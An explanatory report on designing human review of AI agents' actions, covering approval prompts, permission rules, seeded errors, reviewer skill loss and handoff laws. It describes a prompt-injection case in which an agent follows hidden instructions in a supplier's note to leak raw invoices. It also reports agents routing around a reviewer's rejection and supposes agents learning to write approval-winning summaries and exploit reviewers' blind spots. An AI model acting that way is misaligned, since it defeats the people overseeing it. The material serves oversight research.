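When an agent asks for permission to act, the prompt often describes a command, such as "send report.csv to the auditor". *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) explains how a harmless-looking command can break a rule. In its example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoices into a file. The file name looks ordinary and the auditor is an approved recipient, so a person who sees only the final command has no reason to refuse.

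The alternative prompt quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action. It then describes the combined effect of the earlier steps and the new one: the attachment contains raw invoice rows, and sending it would give them to the auditor. Each statement links to the recorded events behind it. The information comes from a program that records what the agent does, not from the agent's account. The prompt doesn't call the action a violation, so the reviewer must decide whether it is one.

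Hossain and colleagues compared four prompts, testing each on 20 volunteers. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's rules.

| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
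| Restriction, linked events and consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The last two prompts contained the same facts, so the difference between them is the effect of better organisation. After adjustment, the consequence prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The estimate that it saved about five seconds is slightly more certain. The consequence prompt didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either prompt.

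The furniture order has the same structure. "Refund £640" is an ordinary action, and so was the agent's earlier request to cancel the pending payment. A consequence prompt would state their combined effect: "This pays the customer £640. If the provider also cancels the pending payment, the customer will have paid nothing for the sofa." A reviewer who reads that doesn't have to remember the cancellation request or work out why it matters.

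But reviewers could come to trust the consequence statement as uncritically as they trusted the recommendation. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and say the next study should include wrong statements. Their recording program detected 107 of 120 violations, so even under test conditions some would have reached reviewers with no sign of the problem. When the program blocked suspicious actions without human review, the share of attack runs in which one agent did something unauthorised fell from 43% to 5%. Where software can check a condition reliably, it is better to block the action than to depend on a well-worded prompt.

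### What practitioners want from a prompt

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 58% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done and 56% wanted finer limits on what it could do. However, 42% said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning or stop reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information, which suggests that they didn't simply want more text.

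The practitioners also judged actions by whether they could undo them. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for those that are hard to reverse. In a refund queue, the shop can correct a note on an account in seconds but may never recover £640 sent to the wrong person, so the prompt to approve a refund should look different from the prompt to approve a note.

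A rejection can also be ambiguous. One practitioner refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. If a reviewer rejects a £640 refund, the agent might offer £640 in store credit instead. The screen should let the reviewer choose between "not this refund" and "no payment of any kind until the provider answers", and software should enforce the broader refusal.

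Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people under pressure click through familiar prompts. A system that learned from those clicks would turn approvals given out of fatigue into a permanent rule. These findings come from programmers' accounts of their own behaviour, so they are better evidence of what people want than of what would make them more accurate.

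### Rules that people write in advance

If people decide badly when prompts interrupt them, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who don't work in software. The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, covering emails, an airport trip and some purchases. The user's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

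One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the group. The last group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Prompts | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 s |
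| A model, which referred some actions to the person | 54% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The person's own rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection. The difference between the rules and approving every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the rules and the model did not. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar with only the original participants. The time for the rules includes writing them, and the 13-second saving could be due to chance.

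The rules failed because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left them to make those decisions during the day. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, users had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Not every approval was a mistake. When rules prompted 31 people about a call to the airport to confirm the flight, all of them approved it, as did most people in the other groups. Excluding that call, people with rules still approved 61% of the overreach they saw, compared with 32% for people who were asked to approve every action. Selection may explain part of this gap, because people who felt strongly about private data could choose "never" and so didn't see those prompts. But selection can't explain why the rules blocked less in total, since the 40% they blocked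 includes everything that "never" stopped.

For private data, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without interfering with any required action, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". That was understandable, because they didn't know what would come up that day. A support manager can look at last month's cases before setting rules for an agent. Yan similarly recommends previewing which actions each rule would send back for a decision. Narrow rules, such as "never refund an order while a cancellation is open", are easier to commit to. Yan also suggests that the system could propose narrower rules based on repeated approvals, for users to confirm. Given what Salerno and colleagues found, a manager should look at a sample of those approvals before confirming.

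People in all three groups felt equally in control, so a survey of reviewers' satisfaction would not have revealed which design protected them least.

### Two screens for the furniture order

Suppose the customer has passed the identity check, the second payment is still pending, and the agent recommends a refund. Ideally, software would block the refund while the cancellation request is open. If the shop hasn't built that block yet, the decision depends on what the reviewer notices.

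| Part of the screen | Version that invites a click | Version that invites a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Top line | "Recommended: refund £640 (96% confident)" | Customer: "You've taken £640 twice for my sofa. I want the second one back." |
| Evidence | "Customer was charged twice." Payment log on another tab. | Payment log, 10:41: £640 complete; £640 pending. 10:52: agent asked the provider to cancel the pending payment. No answer yet. |
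| First task | None | "What should happen now?" Refund / Wait for the provider / Refuse / Send to a colleague |
| Recommendation | Already visible | Appears after the reviewer answers: "Refund £640" |
| Explanation | "Policy entitles customers charged twice to a refund." | "If the shop refunds £640 and the provider also cancels, the customer pays nothing for the sofa." |
| Agent's record | None | "The agent was wrong in 1 of 6 cases with a pending payment." |
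| Final decision | Large "Approve" button; small "Reject" link that opens a form | The same four choices, in buttons of equal size |
| Ability to undo | Not mentioned | "The shop may not be able to recover this payment." |

A careful reviewer could reach the right decision on either screen. On the first, the reviewer must open another tab, notice the word "pending", remember that a cancellation might follow, and fill in a form to disagree with a recommendation given with 96% confidence. On the second, the reviewer reads the important facts before seeing the recommendation and can choose to wait with one click.

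The second screen combines features that researchers have tested separately, on other tasks, with mixed results. The evidence row is probably its most valuable part, because the largest gains in the study by Hossain and colleagues came from giving people the facts. A shop that can't rebuild its software could start by moving the payment log above the recommendation.

### When an independent judgment is worth the time

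Suppose the second screen makes reviews two thirds longer, as the evidence-only version did in Benk and Miller's experiment. A 4-minute review then takes 6 minutes 40 seconds, and the extra time costs £2.33 at the shop's rates. Suppose the screen also changes decisions as much as forcing did in the meal experiment. Reviewers then catch 19 percentage points more of the wrong recommendations but wrongly change 5 percentage points more of the right ones.

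If the agent is wrong on 4% of £640 refunds, the extra errors that reviewers catch save 0.19 × 0.04 × £640 = £4.86 per case, or £2.53 after paying for the reviewers' time. But reviewers also spoil an extra 4.8% of cases. If each spoiled decision costs the shop more than about £53 in complaints and lost customers, the slower screen loses money overall. A cost that high seems quite likely when the mistake is refusing a customer a £640 refund.

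The result changes for the hard cases that the agent hands over because it is unsure. If the agent is wrong on 40% of them, the extra catches save about £49 per case, and a spoiled decision would have to cost more than £1,500 to cancel the benefit. The effects used in these calculations come from studies of meal photographs and word puzzles, so a company would need to measure its own. Still, how often the agent is wrong seems to matter at least as much as the size of the refund.

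A separate judgment is also of little use when the reviewer has nothing to base it on. Someone who doesn't know the rules on faulty goods can only guess, and may then defend the guess against better advice, much as the fact-checkers gave too much weight to their own impressions. When a single log entry settles the matter, the reviewer can confirm the recommendation in seconds, and requiring them to decide before seeing it only adds delay. In a takeover, the person has to work through the case anyway, so withholding the agent's opinion until the end takes almost no extra time or effort.

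If reviewers spent 6 minutes 40 seconds on every case, the team's 2,400 minutes would cover 360 cases a day instead of 600. The shop should therefore choose in advance which kinds of case get the slower screen, starting with large refunds where a payment is still pending.

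## Testing whether the review works and keeping reviewers able to do it

Once the furniture shop has redesigned its screen, its managers will want to know whether reviewers catch more of the agent's mistakes. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, since the software already records every recommendation a reviewer changes, but it doesn't show how many mistakes reviewers caught. If the agent makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers override 50, those 50 could include anywhere from none to 50 of the wrong ones.

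| What the 50 overrides were | Catch rate | Right recommendations spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corrected an error | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| Half corrected an error, half made one | 25% | 2.8% | 100 |
| All made an error | 0% | 5.6% | 150 |

The override rate is 5% in every row, whether the review has halved errors or increased them by half. A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

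### Finding out what reviewers missed

The shop needs cases with a known correct answer to calculate a catch rate. It also needs to measure the *wrongful override rate*, the share of correct recommendations that reviewers overturn, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would have a catch rate of 100%.

The shop can get both figures by having a second reviewer decide a random sample of closed cases without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. A senior colleague then settles any disagreements. The shop has to look at the cases where the recommendation was wrong, because overall agreement isn't very informative. If the agent is right 96% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything will agree with a flawless second reviewer in 96% of cases. At that accuracy, finding 50 wrong recommendations means redoing about 1,250 cases, which takes 125 hours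 at 6 minutes each. Errors that both reviewers miss aren't counted, so the catch rate will look too high if the two tend to miss the same kinds.

Review time is much easier to measure, and most useful when the shop breaks it down by risk. A reviewer who spends 50 seconds on a £20 refund and 50 seconds on a £640 refund with a pending payment is probably not checking the large one properly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the work gets more complex. They also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. This may be a better sign than time, since a case can stay open while the reviewer is doing something else.

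*Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests how much looking things up can matter, though its reviewer was an AI model checking financial summaries. The model caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may notice some errors without opening a source, but not one that shows only in the payment log.

Later reversals and repeat contacts reveal problems that no internal check would find, such as a refund that went to a closed account. But these signals arrive weeks late and rarely reveal overpayments.

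Asking reviewers how well they are doing is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, or misread the evidence they had.

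### Planting errors in the queue

A *seeded error* is a case with a known mistake that the shop places in the queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. Because the shop knows which case is wrong, nobody has to redo hundreds of cases to find a few errors.

Biro and colleagues tried this in 2025 on work that resembles customer support. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors (PCMed Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*). Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a catch rate of about a quarter to a third for both omissions and factual errors.

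Airports have used the method for much longer, under the name *threat image projection*. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags, and records whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these inserted images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.

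The best source of mistakes for testing reviewers is the agent's own record. The shop can collect wrong recommendations from complaints, appeals and second reviews, then recreate them in copies of other closed cases. The workers who checked emissions figures caught most typing mistakes but missed most broken rules, so a manager could raise or lower the overall catch rate by changing the proportion of each. The shop should therefore report the catch rate for each kind of mistake separately.

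Some seeds should leave something out, such as a record that doesn't mention the unfinished identity check. This is especially important if the shop also uses an AI reviewer. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. The study didn't measure false alarms, so a system that objected to everything could have scored well. The shop can avoid this problem by also planting correct recommendations that look suspicious, such as one based on a genuine double charge for the same sofa.

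Planted errors modelled on known ones can't represent mistakes nobody has discovered yet. Litvak also doesn't know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. The shop will still need some second reviews of ordinary cases to find new kinds of error to plant.

Seeded cases must not harm customers. At the airport, the software told screeners immediately whether the threat they had reported was a false image. If it was, they had to inspect the bag again without it. A shop that alters the recommendation on a live case needs a similar second look, so it is safer to use copies of closed cases with the names changed. The software must block any payment or message from a copy, but the reviewer's screen should look normal. Each copy also needs its own payment log, or a reviewer who looks up the order will see that the shop already refunded it. Someone outside the team should keep the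 list of seeded cases and check every day that none has led to a real action.

**Telling staff.** The screeners knew the airport was monitoring them this way. Reviewers should also know that seeds exist, roughly how common they are and what the shop will do with the results, but not which cases are seeds until they have decided them. A secret programme would be hard to hide, and staff who discovered it would have good reason to resent it.

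Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people are rewarded for it. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results. Screeners at one airport thought that about a third of the false images looked unrealistic, so a bonus could encourage screeners to learn to spot false images instead of bombs.

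### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the shop plants 50 errors and the reviewers catch 35, a catch rate of 70%. The usual formula for the margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the catch rate and *n* the number of seeds. This gives about 13 percentage points either way. The Wilson formula, which is more accurate for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. If reviewers caught only 30 of the next 50, managers couldn't conclude that the review had got worse.

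Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many seeds. If reviewers catch 140 of 200, the interval is 63% to 76%. If the shop made seeds 1% of its queue of 600 cases a day, it could plant six daily. It would have 50 results in under two weeks and 200 in about seven weeks. The seeds would take 24 minutes a day across the whole team.

Judging individual reviewers takes far more seeds. Eight reviewers who share 50 seeds get about six each, and for someone who catches four of six, the interval for their catch rate runs from 30% to 90%. Buser and colleagues studied this problem by calculating *reliability*, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck. Reliability reached 0.7 with about 100 false images per screener, as long as the images were hard enough. That is enough to compare groups. For decisions with consequences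 for one person, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images.

If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted the airport's data well. If 100 seeds give a reliability of 0.7, six give about 0.12. Refund reviewers may differ more or less than screeners do, but a ranking based on six seeds each would mostly reflect chance. If seeds make up 1% of the queue, each reviewer would need about six months to see 100.

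Easy seeds increase the number needed to measure reviewers reliably. As the screeners' average score rose towards 90% and beyond, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189, because nearly everyone did well. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the images that screeners almost always detect.

The airport also tested whether scores on the false images reflected real performance, by sending people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners found the items in 79% of nearly 1,200 tests, and those with higher scores found them more often. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, which would take an average screener from 79% to about 85%. An earlier study had found a connection in one data set but not in another, so this large sample is useful evidence that seeded errors can measure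 real performance. The shop could run a similar test by asking a colleague to pose as a customer with a false claim.

### Why people miss rare errors

Seeded errors should appear in the ordinary queue, because people will probably catch more errors in a special test full of them than they do at work. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in laboratory searches by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of searches from the smartphone game Airport Scanner and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

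The effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. All this research concerns images, and reading a refund record takes a different skill. Still, a similar effect among reviewers would add to the complacency that a reliable agent encourages.

Obvious remedies for people missing rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was a burst of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, by Hopkin, reports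 that for newly trained airport screeners, the improvement from such a burst lasted after threats became rare again.

Seeded errors might work in the same way, by making errors less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this on students searching for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, the students looked for a T or an O, and the researchers inserted extra screens that all contained a target. Four fifths of the extra targets were the same letter. Detection of that letter on the ordinary screens rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance.

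A shop that plants only wrong amounts may therefore teach its reviewers to notice little besides wrong amounts. Becker and colleagues recommend telling people immediately when they miss an inserted target. In their experiment, detection of the rarely inserted letter improved only in the group that got this feedback, though the evidence was weak.

If the aim is to catch more errors rather than to measure the catch rate, adding a second reviewer may work as well as inserting known cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each scan. A second review of every refund would double the reviewing, so it makes sense only for the riskiest ones.

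### Whether reviewers lose their skill

The best-known evidence that AI can cause the skill loss Bainbridge warned about comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for bowel growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared 795 procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of procedures in which doctors found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or season could explain some of the drop. The review found no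 other direct evidence of lost skill in medicine.

A Norwegian trial later tested for the same effect and did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the use of AI. The table shows the share of procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

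| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. This range just excludes a drop as large as the Polish one, but not a smaller loss of skill. The evidence is weaker for the less experienced doctors, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

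The two studies also differed in what they measured and when. The Norwegian count includes only growths of at least 5 mm, so it could miss a decline in finding smaller ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work on others, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps people search less carefully while they are used to having help and recover when they no longer have it. Refund reviewers would be in the Polish doctors' position, because they would still be working with the agent.

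### Rotation, training and practice without the agent

Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They propose many remedies but test none of them.

They suggest *rotation*, which means moving people between tasks or between working with and without AI, as well as enforced breaks. The screeners in the airport study changed position about every 20 minutes. There is some reason for such short spells, since CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) cites a study in which airport screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. That supports limiting time at the screen, but it doesn't show that rotation would help refund reviewers, who have more varied work and can pause between cases. (The Taobao experiment found small benefits from mixed roles, though not because anyone's skill had faded.)

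Mitchell and colleagues also want people to do their underlying task regularly without AI. This is a plausible response to the Polish result, but neither colonoscopy study tested it. The furniture shop could try it with little extra work by combining it with second reviews. If each of its eight reviewers decided four of their colleagues' closed cases a day from the evidence alone, they would practise the whole task and produce 32 independent decisions a day. The shop would have its 1,250 second reviews in about eight weeks. The work would take 192 minutes a day in total, or two fifths of the time the team leaves unscheduled.

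Training has a mixed record. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching reviewers which errors to expect. In Skitka's flight simulator, this helped against wrong instructions but not against omissions. The physicians in Pakistan had taken an AI course and still did worse when given wrong advice. Training people to notice when their attention is slipping seems even less certain to help, because the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were confident about work they had misjudged.

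Planted errors have the most direct support of these proposals, both for measuring performance and, in the laboratory, for improving it. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. A single miss is weak evidence about a reviewer, so it justifies a break but not compulsory retraining. Two of their proposals are new and untested: tracking requests for information, and checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires.

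### Pay, targets and blame

Reviewers who know how to catch errors may still have good reasons not to. Someone paid per case earns four times as much per hour by spending one minute on each instead of four. Speed targets and scorecards like Cigna's also encourage reviewers to work faster. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

Uneven blame can be just as powerful. Suppose a reviewer thinks a recommendation has some chance *p* of being wrong. If a wrongful override brings *b* times as much trouble as a missed error, the reviewer avoids trouble by overriding only when

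*p* > *b* / (*b* + 1)

If missed errors and wrongful overrides bring equal blame, the threshold is 50%. If the reviewer has to explain every wrongful override to a manager but seldom hears about missed errors, *b* might be 5, which raises the threshold to 83%. The reviewer would then approve a £640 refund that they thought was probably wrong. The shop can reduce this imbalance by discussing both kinds of mistake at the same meeting, and by treating an override as reasonable if the evidence supported it at the time.

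Rewards for catching errors might help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but how often a target appeared affected detection more than the reward did. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference to the workers who checked emissions figures. If an organisation rewards reviewers for catching errors, it also needs to count wrongful overrides, or the easiest way to earn the bonus will be to reject more.

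Reviewers also need the authority to reject without a supervisor's agreement, because the extra work of getting it discourages disagreement. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers shouldn't benefit from approval. At the shop, a manager whose bonus depends on how many cases the agent closes shouldn't set the reviewers' targets.

### How corrections reach the agent

Staff can use corrections to improve the agent by rewriting an unclear policy, adding the case to the tests that every new version of the agent must pass, or using it as a training example. For any of these, the shop needs to know why the reviewer changed the recommendation, because a misread return period calls for a fix but an exception for a loyal customer may not. A short list of reasons on the screen would be enough, as long as approving and rejecting take similar effort.

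The approvals are more dangerous because a company can easily mistake them for proof that the agent was right. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that reviewers correct 40 of those but wrongly change 20 of the right ones.

| | Careful reviewers | Tired reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 40 | 10 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 20 | 5 |
| Recommendations approved | 940 | 985 |
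| Approved recommendations that were wrong | 60 | 90 |
| Agent's apparent accuracy | 94% | 98.5% |
| Agent's true accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The agent appears to improve when the reviewers get tired. A manager who trusts the 98.5% might then give each reviewer more cases, which would tire them further. Training the agent on these decisions would teach it that 90 wrong recommendations were right. In both columns, a third of the overrides are wrong, so they also need checking before anyone uses them as examples.

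Another risk is that a system trained to win approval could learn to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, because tired people approve those. It might also learn which failures its reviewers tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and haven't shown it happening in a deployed agent. An organization that uses an outside supplier's agent and never trains it on its own cases faces less of this risk, but it still has the problem of the misleading accuracy figure.

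Mitchell and colleagues would train on approvals only after checking them against an independent measure of oversight quality. The shop's second reviews could provide that measure. The shop could train and test the agent only on cases where the two reviewers agreed independently or a senior colleague settled the answer, and leave out approvals made in less time than it takes to read the record. It must also remove every seeded error from the training data, or the agent will learn from the invented mistakes that reviewers miss.

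## What the law requires of handoffs and human review

If the furniture shop refuses the £640 refund, the customer may want to talk to someone about it. Some laws require companies to put such a customer through to a person, and others require that a person genuinely considered the refusal. A company can meet one duty and fail the other. Its customers might quickly reach an employee who has no power to change anything, or experienced reviewers might decide every case but customers have no way to reach them.

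### The right to reach a person

California's AB 1609, signed on 28 September 2026, sets a time limit for connecting customers to staff. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual national revenue and customers with a California account address.

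During business hours, customers must be able to ask for a person in ordinary ways, such as saying so or choosing a menu option. The company must then make a good-faith effort to either connect them within 15 minutes or give them a specific appointment within one business day. Once connected, a customer shouldn't have to wait more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. The company can't present its chatbot as human.

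The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law exempts hospitals, consumer reporting agencies, lines for business clients, and telephone and water services that comply with the state's rules for those industries. It also doesn't cover services with a free version. A first violation can cost up to $5,000 and each later one up to $10,000, but only public prosecutors can sue. "Commercially reasonable" standards designed to achieve compliance count as a good-faith effort, so one customer's 40-minute wait wouldn't prove a violation.

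The bill's author originally wanted a five-minute limit, as the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) announced in January. Lobbyists at one point asked for an hour, according to GovTech. Early drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) also required a complaints process for customers who couldn't get help from a person, but legislators dropped it. CalChamber (2026), which led a coalition of businesses, still opposed the bill in June because of its cost and a possible loss of service quality. The worry about quality has some basis, since a company that hurried its staff to meet the limit would give each customer less attention.

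AB 1609 doesn't require companies to give employees any information about the customer's case when they transfer a customer. A company complies if it connects someone after 14 minutes to an employee who has no information about the case, and the limit on waiting doesn't include time spent explaining the problem again. Appointments make a good case record more important, because the facts may change before an employee calls the next day. The company's software should update the record just before the call.

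Directive (EU) 2023/2673 gives consumers dealing with an online tool a right to human intervention, but it covers only financial services sold at a distance. Consumers can use the right before they sign a contract and, "in justified cases", afterwards (Council of the European Union, 2023). The directive has applied since 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). Some news reports in July 2026 made the right sound much broader. In *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, for example, Wilson (2026) wrote that "shoppers" would gain it. The reports followed Ireland's own regulations, which the finance minister signed on 3 July, as Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) explains.

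This right mainly lets consumers get a financial product explained. Where another EU law has its own rules on explaining a particular product, those rules apply instead. The right wouldn't help a customer who disputes a payment for a sofa. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) reports that EU consumers had no general right to deal with a person instead of a chatbot.

Spain has gone further with its customer service law, Ley 10/2025. It covers providers of basic services such as water, energy, transport and post, whatever their size. It also covers other companies selling to consumers in Spain if they have at least 250 employees, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Banks and telecoms companies follow their own industry's rules first. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to KPMG (2026), although the law's preamble mentions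 a shorter, six-month period.

A Spanish law published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025) prohibits companies from offering only automated help and lets customers ask for a person at any point. A customer who is unhappy with that person can ask for a supervisor. In a dispute, the company must prove that it complied.

The law's time limit is ambiguous. Companies must answer 95% of requests for a person, "on average", in less than three minutes, which could refer to the average wait or to the share of customers who wait less than three minutes. Suppose the furniture shop's eight reviewers took live requests that arrived at random, with the same average of 4 minutes per case and the same 83% utilisation as before. If handling times varied as much as in the earlier example, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 1.6 minutes, which would meet the limit on the first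 reading. But one customer in five would wait longer than three minutes, and the shop would need ten people to answer 95% of customers in time. Eight reviewers would be enough to meet California's 15-minute target, with fewer than 1% of customers waiting longer.

Spain also comes closer than California to requiring a case record. Companies must give customers a reference code to track each complaint and, on request, a receipt showing its content, date and time. They must also make sure customer service and other departments share information. But the articles on customer contact don't list what a person needs to know when taking over from a bot. A reviewer could have the code and the complaint but no record that the agent asked to cancel the pending payment.

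### When a decision counts as automated

Laws on human review usually apply only to decisions with serious effects. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person get human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

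If a reviewer genuinely considers the case before the decision, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. Otherwise, the company may have to offer a human review afterwards. This gives companies a reason to describe a quick click on "approve" as a human decision.

The EU's Court of Justice limited that defence in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores predicting whether people would repay loans, and a lender refused someone credit after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

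The judgment concerned a score passed from one company to another, so it doesn't settle what happens when staff follow their own company's agent. Its reasoning could still cause trouble for a company whose reviewers approve nearly everything, but a high approval rate wouldn't be enough to decide the matter. A court would also need to know what reviewers do when the agent is wrong.

A refused £640 refund probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 in most cases, though a rejected insurance claim could be. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes a PayPal customer who lost $125 to hackers. The company's chatbot offered her a person four times without connecting her. Elliott notes that laws on human review cover only decisions that legislators consider significant, such as those on credit, housing or health care, and her case didn't qualify.

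Under the UK's new version of Article 22, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The Act lets companies automate more decisions than before, but people affected by significant automated decisions can still ask for human intervention.

### What makes a review meaningful

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that human involvement in Uber's decisions to close several drivers' accounts wasn't meaningful because it was little more than symbolic. Uber's software had flagged the drivers for suspected fraud, and Uber said that employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. But Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and the drivers hadn't had a chance to tell those employees their side.

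Uber lost on this point largely because it had too little evidence. The ruling doesn't establish that the employees were careless, and a company with excellent reviewers could lose in the same way if it couldn't show what they knew and did.

Regulators' guidance is more specific about what reviewers should do. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office advises reviewers to weigh the recommendation instead of applying it routinely, and to consider all the available information. It also says they should have the authority and competence to disagree. The Dutch data protection authority warns in its guidance on meaningful human intervention that time pressure, a lack of knowledge or a confusing screen can undermine a review, even when the reviewer is formally free to disagree.

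The shop's 4-minute reviews, with the payment log on the screen, might well meet these standards. The shop would find that much harder to argue on a day with 2,400 cases and a minute for each, even with the same staff and written policy.

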